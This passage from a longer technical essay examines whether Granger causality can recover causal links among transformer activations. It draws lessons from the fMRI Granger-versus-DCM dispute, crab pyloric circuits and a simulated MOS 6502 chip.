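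Those links cannot be direct connections inside the network. Layer 5 at "York" takes its input from layer 4 at "York" and at earlier tokens, not from layer 5 at "New", which the network can compute at the same time. So when one layer-5 feature predicts another at the next token, the explanation lies in the layers below or in the text. The links may still describe well how concepts follow one another in writing.

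The text is a common driver of every activation in a forward pass, because each activation is a function of the tokens so far. The tokens also follow strong patterns, so prediction at this level is almost guaranteed. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies Granger's definition to a prompt and the model's reply, and concludes that the prompt Granger-causes the reply at every step, provided only that the output depends on the prompt. It also notes Pearl's objection that this is mere association.

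### What an activation can and cannot reach

When the text is fixed in advance, an activation can affect only activations in higher layers, at the same token or later ones, as a diagram in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) shows. It reaches later tokens only through attention in a higher layer.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a link that obeys this rule. In "the dogs that the woman sees", a layer-0 feature that marks plural nouns is active on "dogs". It affects a layer-5 feature that is active on the final verb and involved in choosing plural verbs. According to the paper, the vast majority of permitted links between features are weak and unimportant.

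When the model generates text, a deep layer can also influence a shallower one at a later token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that this happens only through the token the model chooses, which is fed back in as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits. They propose an architecture that also feeds the model's probabilities for many candidate tokens back into its first layer, so that more information gets through.

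A component can strongly predict activity in an earlier layer that its output cannot reach, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher runs a model over 100,000 tokens of articles about New York. A head in layer 5 fires on "New", which occurs 1,000 times. A feature in layer 2 fires on "York", which occurs 500 times, 400 of them straight after "New". The chance that the feature fires at any given token is 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%. If the head fired on the previous token, the chance is 400 in 1,000, or 40%.

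The feature's own past is almost useless for predicting it, because "York" hardly ever follows "York". The error variance of a forecast without the head is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.00498. Including the head lowers it to about 0.00340, so GC is about 0.38. Multiplying GC by the number of tokens gives a test statistic of about 38,000, well above the significance threshold of 3.84.

The researcher runs the same articles again and sets the head's output to zero at every "New". That output is an excellent predictor of the layer-2 feature at "York", but removing it doesn't change the feature, because the network computes layer 2 without using anything from layer 5.

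The result could be different if the model were writing the articles. Silencing the head might make "York" less likely, so that the model sometimes wrote "Jersey" instead and the feature did not activate. The head would then affect the feature through the choice of word. The recorded activations can be identical whether the model wrote "New York" or read it, so a researcher also has to state whether the text could have changed.

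False links of this kind, from deep layers to shallow ones, are likely to be common. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so their deeper activations at one token should predict the next token very well, and therefore also the shallow features that respond to it. A better language model could produce stronger false links. Conditioning on the whole preceding text would remove them in theory, since every activation is a function of that text, but no ordinary regression can extract as much from the raw text as the network does.

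### Using impossible links to measure errors

If a test on fixed text detects a link that the architecture rules out, that link is certainly false. A researcher can therefore check a method by running it on pairs that cannot be linked, with the same settings as in the real search, and counting how many pass.

Suppose the researcher tests 10,000 pairs in which the source is in layer 5 and the target is in layer 2 at the next token. At a 5% threshold, about 500 should pass by chance. If 3,000 pass, the false-positive rate on these pairs is 30% rather than the expected 5%. Suppose also that 4,000 of 10,000 pairs pass in the permitted direction, from layer 2 to layer 5 at the next token. If the text creates false links equally often in both directions, false links could account for up to about 3,000 of those 4,000.

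Treating layers as time allows a similar check. In a standard transformer, two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other at the same token, because both read the residual stream before either has written to it. GPT-2 small has 66 such pairs in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 792. Any causal link a method reports within one of these pairs at the same token is false. Methods that only consider links from lower layers to higher ones skip these pairs, so the researcher has to include them deliberately.

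But the two directions are probably not equally prone to error. Deep activations predict the next token unusually well, which may make the false-positive rate higher for impossible links than for permitted ones. Heads in the same layer may also resemble each other more than heads several layers apart. A fair comparison would match the pairs on how often they fire, how many layers separate them and how well each source predicts the next token. Even then, the check would not estimate how many real links the method misses.

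### Why exact relationships are a problem

Granger tests belong to a wider field called causal discovery, which tries to infer a graph of causes from recorded data. Many of its methods look for conditional independence. If X adds no information about Z once we know Y, the method removes any direct link between X and Z. This assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the true graph rather than a coincidence.

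Exact relationships break the faithfulness assumption. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Once we know X, we also know Y, so Y adds no information about Z. A method that assumes faithfulness then removes the link from Y to Z, even though Y is the direct cause. In a transformer, X could be the residual stream entering layer 5, Y the output of a head in layer 5, and Z something in layer 6 that uses that output.

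Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show that causal graphs themselves are the problem when some variables are exact functions of others. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their average and Z the average plus some noise. Once you know either X or Y, learning the other doesn't help you predict Z. No causal graph can represent both of these independences and also show that Z depends on X and Y. They include computer programs among the systems with such exact relationships, and propose replacing causal graphs with models that build every variable from a set of independent underlying factors. The input tokens are the obvious candidates for these factors in a language model, but tokens in real text are far from independent.

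*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in an online series about circuits, concludes that "no faithful DAG exists over network activations". (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) That is right for a complete recording, but less clear for the partial recordings that researchers use. If they keep 50 heads and ignore everything else, the ignored parts add variation that the 50 heads do not fully determine, which works somewhat like noise. Yin and colleagues treat the leftover error in their regressions this way, as approximation error rather than randomness in the model. But many heads read the same ignored activations, so the "noise" they share is a hidden common driver.

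Li, Dai and colleagues propose to avoid assuming faithfulness by searching all possible graphs for the sparsest one that fits the data. This favours the right answer in the example of the average. With 1,000 numbers in the list, the true graph has 1,001 links, one from each number to the average and one from the average to Z. A graph in which every number affects both the average and Z has 2,000 links. But this method cannot identify the true graph in the chain of X, Y and Z, because a graph in which X causes both Y and Z also has two links and fits equally well.

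The search is also practical only for small graphs. Li, Dai and colleagues speed it up by searching exhaustively only around the variables with exact relationships. In a fully recorded network, this doesn't make the search faster, because every activation computed from others has an exact relationship with them.

Complete and exact recordings still have large advantages over recordings from a brain. The researcher can record any common driver and condition on it without measurement noise. In brain recordings, slow sampling or delayed blood flow can reverse the apparent direction of a link. This can't happen in a transformer, because the order of computation is known. The researcher can also choose the text and collect as much data as computing power allows.

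The parts of a transformer don't vary independently. In a brain, random fluctuations in one region act like small natural experiments, because they change that region without at first changing others, and an observer can look for their effects elsewhere. A head in a transformer varies only when the text varies, and then much of the rest of the network varies too.

More recordings of the same kind cannot make up for this. Two rules for how a model responds can fit the same recordings and still predict different effects for a change that the recordings never include (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, 2026).

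### Structure in the data and structure in the network

A transformer that predicts well has learned something about the causal relationships in its data. Those relationships are easy to confuse with the structure of the transformer itself.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast artificial time series whose true causes they knew. Each variable depended on certain past values of itself and others, plus independent noise. They then measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past input. Their main theorem states that past variable j is a direct cause of variable i exactly when

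average of ( slope of log p(X_i now | all past values) with respect to that past value of X_j )² > 0

A past value is a cause if changing it slightly would alter the predicted distribution in at least some situations. The theorem requires that no hidden variable creates false dependence, that no cause acts within a single time step, that the model includes enough past time steps, and that faithfulness holds.

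In their simulations, the method matched or beat standard ones, including Granger tests, and its lead was clearest when the series had many variables, long delays or complicated relationships. It began to report false links when they hid some of the variables. To rank the links, they traced each forecast back through the network to its inputs, using a technique related to gradients. Attention weights, which many people read as showing influence, revealed little about the true causes in deep transformers but much more in single-layer models.

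The graphs this method recovers describe the process that produced the data. If the series were wind and temperature, a link from one to the other would mean that wind affects temperature. We couldn't learn from it which head carried the information about wind, or whether any single head did. Wang, Wang and Huang note that the theorem works with any model that fits the data's conditional distribution, and that they chose transformers because they scale well. Two networks with different circuits would give the same graph if they made the same forecasts, so we can't use the graph to determine which circuit either network uses.

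Their assumptions also fit the data better than they fit the network. The artificial series had independent noise in every variable, so no variable was an exact function of the others. The trained transformer's activations lack that noise, so faithfulness would fail if someone searched for causes among them instead.

The link from the layer-5 head to the layer-2 feature in the New York example reflects structure in the data in the same way. "York" often follows "New" in English, so in any network that responds to both words, activations on "New" will predict later activations on "York", however the network is wired.

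## What did the dispute over Granger causality in fMRI settle?

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether Granger causality (GC) can work on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, in which a brain region that acts first may appear to act second. A researcher studying a transformer, by contrast, knows which activations the network computes first.

### What an fMRI scanner records

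When neurons in a region become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygenated blood. The scanner detects the resulting magnetic change, not the firing of the neurons. The haemodynamic response function (HRF) describes how this signal changes after a brief burst of neural activity. The signal usually peaks 4 to 6 seconds after the burst and then returns to its starting level, often after dipping below it (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*).

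Neural signals can pass through several brain regions between two fMRI images, because scanners commonly take one image every one or two seconds. *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* (Wen, Rangarajan and Ding, 2013) cites recordings in which neighbouring visual areas of a monkey's brain responded 20 milliseconds apart, and others in which activity in distant regions of the human brain peaked 100 to 200 milliseconds apart.

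The timing of the HRF also differs between regions. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models*, which tests network methods on simulated scans, varies this timing by 0.5 seconds to match what researchers have observed. That is longer than any of the neural delays above.

A small example shows how a slow response can reverse the apparent direction of a link. Let X be independent noise with variance 1, and let X drive Y one step later:

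Y(t) = X(t−1) + noise of variance 0.25

Suppose the recording shows Y immediately but shows X three steps late. The recorded value of X at time t is then X(t−3). The recorded value of Y two steps earlier is X(t−3) plus noise, so Y's recorded past helps predict X's recorded present. It reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2, which makes GC from Y to X ln 5, or about 1.61. GC from X to Y is 0, because X is recorded too late to help forecast Y. The test therefore gives a strong result in the wrong direction.

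A real hemodynamic response starts almost immediately and builds up slowly, instead of delaying the signal and then releasing it all at once. This makes a large difference to Granger causality.

### A network with a known source

In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) tested GC on seizures whose source they already knew. They used rats bred to have absence epilepsy, in which the animal briefly stops moving during a seizure. The seizures last about 20 seconds and recur about once a minute when the rat is at rest. Earlier recordings with electrodes inside the brain had traced the seizures to the part of the somatosensory cortex that processes touch from the face.

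The researchers scanned six conscious rats, taking an image every 3 seconds, while electrodes on the skull recorded the seizures. They injected a contrast agent so that the scans tracked blood volume instead of oxygenation. For the connectivity analysis, they chose three regions with different blood responses: the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that may help control seizures.

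For each pair of regions, they calculated GC in both directions and subtracted one from the other. They then shifted each region's signal by a random amount of time, and repeated this 999 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

They ran this analysis first on the scanner's signals as they were, and then again after deconvolution, which meant estimating each region's HRF and using it to work back to the neural activity that would have produced the scan. In the table, a positive number means that the first region predicted the second better than the second predicted the first.

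| Pair of regions | Raw signals | After deconvolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex → striatum | −0.047 (p < 0.001) | 0.017 (p = 0.038) |
| Cortex → thalamus | 0.000 (no clear direction) | 0.032 (p = 0.002) |
| Striatum → thalamus | 0.011 (p = 0.023) | 0.010 (p = 0.046) |

On the raw signals, the striatum appeared to drive both other regions. This result was reported with the most confidence of any in the table, but it was also the most wrong. After deconvolution, the cortex appeared to drive the other two regions, as the electrode studies had led the researchers to expect.

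A possible explanation is that the driving region had by far the slowest blood response. In the cortex, where the seizures begin, the estimated HRF was 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus.

David and colleagues then placed electrodes inside the brains of five other rats and analysed 72 seizures. On average, the first spike in the cortex peaked 5.5 milliseconds before the one in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the one in the striatum, although in one rat the thalamus came first. A separate measure of directed coupling also showed the cortex driving the other two regions. The measure showed no consistent direction between the striatum and the thalamus, so the electrode recordings don't support the third link in the deconvolved results.

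This experiment is a convincing counterexample to using GC on raw fMRI signals, but weaker evidence that deconvolution solves the problem in general. The study covers one network of three regions, results varied from rat to rat, and two of the three deconvolved links only just reached significance. The cortex's response was also abnormally slow, so the distortion in a healthy brain may be smaller. But a researcher studying a healthy human brain usually has no electrode recordings to check which answer is correct.

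### Granger causality against dynamic causal modelling

David and colleagues also analysed the scans with dynamic causal modelling (DCM), the main rival to GC in brain imaging. DCM starts from a model of neural activity that the scanner cannot see. In its simplest form,

rate of change of neural activity = A × current activity + C × outside input

where the matrix A contains the strengths of the connections between regions and C determines where the input enters. Further equations describe how neural activity changes blood flow and how blood flow changes the scan. The researcher fits all of these together for several candidate networks. The networks then compete on model evidence, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the parameter values that the model allows. This average rewards a good fit and penalises unnecessary complexity.

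The rat study compared 15 candidate networks, five for each possible driver. The evidence across all six rats favoured the cortex as the driver, although in two of them the best single network had the striatum instead. DCM had some help that GC did not, because the researchers gave it the seizure times from the skull electrodes as the outside input.

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who led the development of DCM, discussed the rat results in a commentary for non-specialists, *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Friston, 2009). Alard Roebroeck and colleagues, who had earlier used GC to map influences across the brain, took the commentary to mean that nobody should use GC or temporal precedence with fMRI. Friston replied in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (Friston, 2011) that he had not meant this, and apologised for his "superficial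 and dismissive treatment" of GC. He said he objected to the autoregressive models behind the test, not to the idea that causes precede their effects.

An autoregressive model predicts each recorded signal from earlier ones. If the recordings are distorted versions of neural activity, the model also describes relationships among the distortions. According to David and colleagues, GC tests for dependence among recorded responses regardless of how those responses arose, while DCM models the hidden activity that caused them.

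Friston and Roebroeck then joined two other researchers to write the closing paper of the exchange, Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011), *Effective connectivity*. Like Leamer, they treat GC as a test of precedence, not of what happens when somebody changes a cause. They also report broad agreement that finding causal influence in brain scans requires a state-space model, which has one set of equations for the hidden neural activity and another for how that activity produces the recording. GC is compatible with such a model, and some researchers had already begun adding blood responses to Granger models.

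Even the corrected GC analysis of the rats does not meet this standard. David and colleagues estimated the neural activity first and the connections afterwards. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues consider this two-stage approach inferior to estimating everything together, because an error in the estimated blood response can be mistaken for a difference in connectivity.

They also discuss a "missing time" problem, in which slow sampling makes different networks indistinguishable. Similarly, if a filmed wheel makes three quarters of a turn clockwise between frames, it looks as if it made a quarter turn counterclockwise. Two brain regions, X and Y, whose activity rises and falls in a cycle can produce the same slow recording whether X pushes Y up and Y pushes X down, or the reverse. A continuous-time model makes the possible networks explicit, but it needs prior assumptions to choose between them.

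DCM has limitations too. It can only compare networks that a researcher proposes. Ten regions have 90 possible directed links and therefore 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible networks, far too many to test one by one. Friston and others describe DCM's parameters as causal influences, but DCM usually estimates them from recordings alone. *When Two Become One* points out that DCM, like GC, therefore cannot distinguish causal structures that would produce the same data.

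By 2013, the two sides had largely agreed on what each method was for. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) uses GC to detect functional connectivity, which is statistical dependence between regions, and DCM to identify models of effective connectivity, which is the causal influence of one region on another. Anil Seth is one of the leading developers of Granger methods for neuroscience, so this view had support from the Granger side as well as from DCM's supporters. On this view, a GC result in a brain scan supports only the claim that one region's activity predicts another's.

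### How well do the methods recover simulated networks?

The rat study tested one small network, but Smith, Miller and colleagues (2011) tested many in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, using artificial scans from networks they had designed. Their data are available as the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, which contains 28 simulations with 50 simulated people in each.

The four basic simulations had 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions, with the largest made up of ten groups of five, according to *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* uses the same simulator and describes how it works. Each region receives an input that switches on and off at random, staying on for 2.7 seconds and off for 10 seconds on average. Neural activity passes along the network's connections, and a model of blood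 flow turns it into a scan.

Smith and colleagues tested which methods could find the connections and which could also find their directions. Several methods that ignore time order did well at finding connections, including partial correlation, which measures how closely two regions vary together after accounting for all the others. Lag-based methods, which include GC, performed "very poorly".

Every method had difficulty identifying the direction of connections. The most successful was Patel's τ, which doesn't use time order either. It compares how often region A is active when region B is active with how often B is active when A is. But it may do little better than chance on a large network. In *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI*, Patel's τ scored 0.55 at recovering the 50-region network, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports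 0.95 for its own method, which fits a model of neural activity and blood flow together, but developers rarely test their own methods as hard as others do.

Smith and colleagues generated their data by running a DCM model in reverse, from known connections to artificial scans, and these simulations have drawn a serious objection. *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* argues that "connectivity" means different things in different methods, and that the data may not contain the kind of interaction that some methods look for. If so, those methods' failure to find it would be trivial. Later researchers have kept using the simulator, but more cautiously. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* uses it to test a multivariate form of GC, adds networks based on macaque brain anatomy, and accepts that any simulator's realism is open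 to question.

The objection is a good reason not to judge prediction in general by NetSim. It is a weaker defense of GC for fMRI, because real brains also have short neural delays and slow blood responses.

Defenders of GC also replied that researchers seldom rely on one person's scan. If blood responses vary at random between people, a region that looks too early in one person will look too late in another, and the errors should largely cancel. Wen and colleagues cite simulations by Schippers and colleagues in which the group-level directions found in the scans agreed well with those in the neural signals. But averaging can't remove a difference between regions that everyone shares. In David and colleagues' rats, the cortex had the slowest blood response across the group, and the group result for the raw signals was wrong, with high statistical confidence.

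### Can researchers trust a change in Granger causality?

Wen and colleagues proposed a more modest use for the method, which was to compare GC between two experimental conditions, such as paying attention and not paying attention. Even if the scan distorts the amount of GC, a rise from one condition to the other might still reflect a rise in neural influence.

To test this, they simulated two regions in steps of 50 milliseconds. Each region's activity depended on its own previous value, the other region's previous value and noise. They varied the coupling strength to represent different conditions. Then they blurred the signals with a standard HRF, kept one value every 2 seconds and added 20% noise. They ran 100 experiments and checked in each whether GC in the artificial scans rose along with GC in the neural signals.

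When the influence ran in only one direction, GC in that direction rose with the neural influence in 95% of experiments, and GC in the wrong direction did so in 1%. When each region influenced the other, GC showed the correct relationship in only 50% of cases, but a false one in 0.5%.

Granger causality in fMRI was less reliable when the timing of the blood response differed between brain regions. If the difference between two regions had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, researchers would detect the correct relationship in 27.5% of cases and a false one in 8%. If they could measure the difference and correct for it, these figures would be 37% and 2%.

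This is a useful defence of GC, but it gives up on establishing whether a link exists, which matters most in a search for circuits. Wen and colleagues say that slow sampling and noise can produce GC in a scan when the neural signals have none, and that significance tests do not prevent this. Their method can help show that a link grew stronger if the researcher already has reason to believe the link exists.

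They also simulated only two regions and left the problem of a third region to future research. A common driver can also change between conditions. In the earlier example, where Z drives both X and Y, GC from X to Y was 1.02 even though X has no effect on Y. If the variance of Z doubles in a second condition, GC rises to about 1.56, and a researcher would see a clear increase in a link that doesn't exist in either condition.

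Wen and colleagues also offer some evidence from real scans. In one study, people performed better when GC was stronger from a brain network that directs attention to one that reorients it, and worse when GC was stronger in the opposite direction. Theory had predicted both results, which makes them more persuasive than a link found by searching the data. But a change in alertness that affected both networks and performance could still produce such a pattern.

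### When a slow response does no harm

Researchers kept applying GC to fMRI after 2013, although *Mapping distinct timescales of functional interactions among brain networks* acknowledges that many of their colleagues considered the results spurious. Part of the disagreement depended on a mathematical question about the HRF, which Novelli and colleagues took up in 2025. Novelli's co-authors include Lionel Barnett and Seth, who work on GC, and Adeel Razi, who works on DCM.

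A slow response does not necessarily destroy information. Suppose that R is the recording of a neural signal X, and that it mixes X's present and past values like this:

R(t) = X(t) + 1.6 X(t−1) + 1.92 X(t−2) + 2.05 X(t−3) + 2.05 X(t−4) + …

(The weight on the value n steps back is (n + 1) × 0.8ⁿ.) The response to a burst in X peaks three to four steps late and then fades, much as an HRF does. Yet a short formula recovers X exactly:

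X(t) = R(t) − 1.6 R(t−1) + 0.64 R(t−2)

R's past therefore determines X's past. If another region, Y, has a response that can be undone in the same way, its recorded past contains the same information as its neural past. If Y's neural past does not help forecast X, then Y's recorded past cannot help forecast R, because X(t) is the only part of R(t) that R's past does not determine. This holds even if Y's response is much faster than X's.

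Engineers call a response with this property minimum-phase. Three conditions define it:

- The output depends only on present and past inputs.
- A finite input always gives a finite output.
- Another filter that meets the first two conditions can reverse it.

A pure delay fails the last condition, because undoing a three-step delay requires values from three steps in the future. That is why the delayed recording of X in the first example produced a false link.

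Earlier mathematical work had shown that a minimum-phase HRF creates no false links in principle, but nobody had settled whether the HRF is minimum-phase. Novelli and colleagues simplified three commonly used models of the blood response to linear systems and worked out when each is minimum-phase. They also checked the standard HRF curve that many software packages use.

The standard curve is minimum-phase at its usual settings and over a wide range around them. Whether the other models are minimum-phase depends largely on ε, the ratio of the signal from inside the blood vessels to the signal from the tissue around them. The model by Drysdale and colleagues is minimum-phase only when ε is above 0.9. For the model by Stephan and colleagues, the default for DCM in a popular software package, ε must be above 1.27. A third model, by Havlicek and colleagues, is minimum-phase for a range of plausible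 values, but this also depends on how quickly blood passes through the veins and how long the vessels resist stretching.

The Stephan model assumes an average ε of 1.28, which is very close to the threshold. Published values include both 0.4 and 1.43, so a real brain region could fall on either side. Novelli and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because the response curves at 1 and 1.28 are almost identical, but they have not yet simulated how many false links would result.

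Two limits remain even if these models are right. One is the initial dip, a brief fall in the signal before it rises, which some researchers report and others dispute. A two-step response shows why it causes trouble:

R(t) = −0.5 X(t) + X(t−1)

Solving for X gives X(t) = 2X(t−1) − 2R(t), so any error in the estimate of X doubles at every step, and R's past no longer determines X's past. If X drives Y, then Y's past contains traces of X that can supply the missing information, and Y appears to influence X. Few studies at ordinary scanner strengths have reported a dip, though stronger magnets may make it more visible.

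The other limit is slow sampling, which affects nearly every fMRI study. The formula that recovered X needed R's value at every step, but a scanner that takes one image every 2 seconds keeps only one value in 40 if neural signals change every 50 milliseconds. Measurement noise also makes the recovery inexact.

This result implies that unequal blood responses alone should not have reversed the direction in the rats, if the blood-volume model that David and colleagues fitted was roughly right. That model is also minimum-phase when simplified to a linear system, because each of its stages smooths the signal in a way that another filter could undo. The 3-second gap between images and the noise in the scans probably contributed to the reversal. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' simulations, in which blurring the signals with an HRF left GC almost unchanged, while slow sampling and noise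 created false links.

### Which problems remain when a researcher reads activations directly?

Saving a transformer's activations directly avoids the blood-flow delay and slow sampling of fMRI. Much of the dispute between GC and DCM also does not apply, because it concerned how to model neural activity that the scanner cannot measure directly. The poor record of GC in fMRI is therefore not by itself a reason to expect it to fail on activations.

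Unrecorded drivers can still produce false links. A minimum-phase response guarantees only that the scanner adds no false links to those already in the neural signals. If an unrecorded common driver makes X predict Y in the brain, even a perfect scanner would record that false link, and neither deconvolution nor faster scanning would remove it. The same applies to a transformer when a researcher analyses only some of its activations.

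The problem of pooled signals also applies to neural networks. Of the complications Smith and colleagues added to their simulations, the most striking damage came from misplaced region boundaries, which made one recorded signal mix the activity of several true regions. They therefore warn against relying on standard anatomical maps.

A researcher can easily make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose a feature in layer 2 affects a feature in layer 5, which affects another in layer 8. If the researcher decides that the layer-2 and layer-8 features mean the same thing and adds their activations, the combined signal will both predict the layer-5 feature and depend on it. The resulting map will show a loop, which a single forward pass cannot contain. Recording only the size of an attention head's output vector poses a similar risk. The vector can carry different information on different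 inputs, and its size does not show whether the part that predicts a later head is the part that the later head uses.

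## How has Granger analysis done on systems whose wiring is known?

Neuroscientists rarely have a wiring diagram to check their results against. *Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting*, for example, compares inferred links with true ones in a simulated network of 100 neurons. For recordings from a salamander's retina, whose true links are unknown, it describes its results only as effective interactions.

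Researchers have checked Granger causality (GC) directly on a small circuit of crab neurons, a microprocessor and simulated signals. None of these tests involves the slow blood-flow response that brain scanners measure, so any errors must come from something else.

### A circuit of crab neurons

A crab's stomach passes small food particles to the gut and keeps larger ones for more chewing. A cluster of 26 neurons controls this, and about a third of them form the pyloric circuit, which repeats a three-part rhythm. The pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire a burst first, followed by the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and then the pyloric (PY) neurons.

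Researchers worked out the wiring by recording inside the cells and removing them from the circuit. Three groups of neurons have six possible links between them, and five of these exist:

- PD → LP and PD → PY
- LP → PD and LP → PY
- PY → LP

PY has no link to PD. All five real links are inhibitory, so activity in the source makes the target less likely to fire. The rhythm starts with a pacemaker neuron that bursts on its own and always fires together with the PD neurons. The LP and PY neurons fire as they recover from inhibition.

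Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings from four crabs. They converted each neuron group's spikes into a smooth firing rate and tested all six possible directed links between groups, using the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, or about 40% of a cycle. They found the same three links in every crab: PD → LP, LP → PY and PY → PD.

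Only the first two links are real, and the analysis missed three others: PD → PY, LP → PD and PY → LP. The three links it reported form a ring in the order the neurons fire, so a researcher could have drawn the same ring just by watching the rhythm. The agreement between the four crabs doesn't support the result either, because they all shared the rhythm that produced the error.

The PD neurons would burst on schedule without any signal from PY, but PY always fires shortly before them. The 400-millisecond window probably made PY seem to influence PD more. Late in each cycle, the PD neurons have been silent for longer than that, so the window contains no PD spikes whether their next burst is 50 or 300 milliseconds away. A PY burst shows how far the cycle has advanced, which improves the forecast.

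Kispersky and colleagues kept the window short because one covering a whole cycle would have removed real links along with the false one. Lizier and Prokopenko found the same problem in their cellular automaton, where each cell's own past predicted its behaviour so well that its neighbours added little to the prediction.

### Removing the rhythm

To check that the rhythm was responsible, Kispersky and colleagues tried the same method on signals without a rhythm. They generated pairs of random signals in which the second followed the first by 200 milliseconds. GC was about 1.07 when the correlation between the signals was 80%, and about 1.06 when it was −80%. At 20% and −20%, GC was about 0.1, which was still clearly significant. Unrelated signals gave no significant link. GC therefore detected inhibition well, despite doubts raised in some earlier work.

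They also simulated three neurons that fired irregularly, about 2.5 times a second. When each neuron inhibited the next in a ring, the method found exactly those three links. When they wired the neurons like the crab circuit, it found four of the five real links and narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06). The false link from the model PY neuron to the model PD neuron did not appear (p = 0.33). This is the best evidence that the rhythm caused the error, because the wiring was the same as in the crab.

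Even when a link is real, its GC may not reveal how strong the connection is. Kispersky and colleagues examined 84 simulated pyloric circuits with widely varying connection strengths. For each of the five real links, the strength of the connection explained between 0% and 5% of the variation in GC. The nonexistent PY → PD link had an average GC of 0.22 in the 29 circuits with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the other 55. (The 84 circuits were 12 designs, each run at seven temperatures, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.)

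Kispersky and colleagues say this happens because a connection's effect also depends on how readily the target neuron responds. A weak connection to a responsive neuron can have the same effect as a strong connection to an unresponsive one, and GC gives a single number that doesn't separate strength from responsiveness. They had also chosen circuits that all produced roughly the same three-part pattern, which favours circuits where one property makes up for another.

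In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, a commentary on these results, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) expected the problem to be worse in vertebrates. Vertebrate brains often have spare neurons, so a circuit's output can stay the same when some connections are missing. Srinivasan and Stevens argued that GC would then find links where there are none. They based this argument on a mammalian breathing circuit but did not test GC on it.

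### Better models of the same circuit

Two years later, a team that included all three authors of the crab study returned to the problem. Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity*, modelled the spikes themselves instead of a smoothed firing rate:

chance of a spike now = S( baseline + effects of the neuron's own past spikes + effects of other neurons' past spikes )

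S is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For each pair of neurons, the model estimates how much a spike in one changes the other's chance of firing at each delay. Gerhard and colleagues used the sum of these changes as the strength of the link.

All six links were highly significant, including PY → PD, which doesn't exist. But that link was the weakest in all four crabs, and removing it left the correct wiring. LP → PY also came out weak, which agrees with direct measurements of the connections. About 30 seconds of recording was enough for stable results. Gerhard and colleagues needed both changes, the spike model and the new measure of strength, to recover the wiring.

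This is an improvement, but they needed to know roughly how many links to expect before they could choose a cutoff. The significance tests alone would not have ruled out PY → PD.

Three of the model's strong links (LP → PD, PY → LP and PD → PY) also run against the firing order. The model made them strongly inhibitory because the target never fired soon after the source. But the target could be silent then without any connection, simply because its turn comes later in the cycle. Separating the false link from the two real ones that follow the firing order is therefore a harder test. The model did this in all four crabs, though the evidence comes from only one missing link.

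Shorten and colleagues tested two methods of estimating transfer entropy, the nonlinear form of GC, on a simulated pyloric circuit. The older method divided time into 50-millisecond bins and used seven bins of history, or 350 milliseconds. Their new method used the exact times between spikes. Both methods conditioned on the third neuron when testing a link between the other two.

Nine simulations with six possible links each gave 54 tests. The new method made two mistakes, both missed links, while the older method found a false PY → PD link in every simulation. A probable reason is that the new method accounts for the time since a neuron last fired. The length of a long silence then indicates how far the cycle has advanced, whereas the older method's bins show only that the neuron has not fired for 350 milliseconds.

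The simulation was a favourable setting because Shorten and colleagues had data from every relevant neuron and 20,000 spikes from each target. They expected inferred links to match the wiring only under such conditions. Still, their result and the spike model suggest that the crab circuit's false link came from how researchers represented the past rather than from an inherent limit of prediction.

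### A microprocessor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 main transistors and their connections. This made it possible to simulate the chip exactly while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

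Jonas and Kording combined the switching of nearby transistors into one signal for each of five areas of the chip, then calculated GC between pairs of areas while conditioning on the others. Two areas belonged to the decoder, which turns program instructions into control signals. The other three contained registers, which hold numbers; the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic; and the status bits, which record facts about those results.

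| Link | GC result | On the actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder → status bits | Found | Real |
| Registers → accumulator | Found | Real |
| Decoder → registers | Found | Consistent with the chip's design |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found in Donkey Kong | The two parts work independently |
| Accumulator → registers | Missing in Pitfall | Real |

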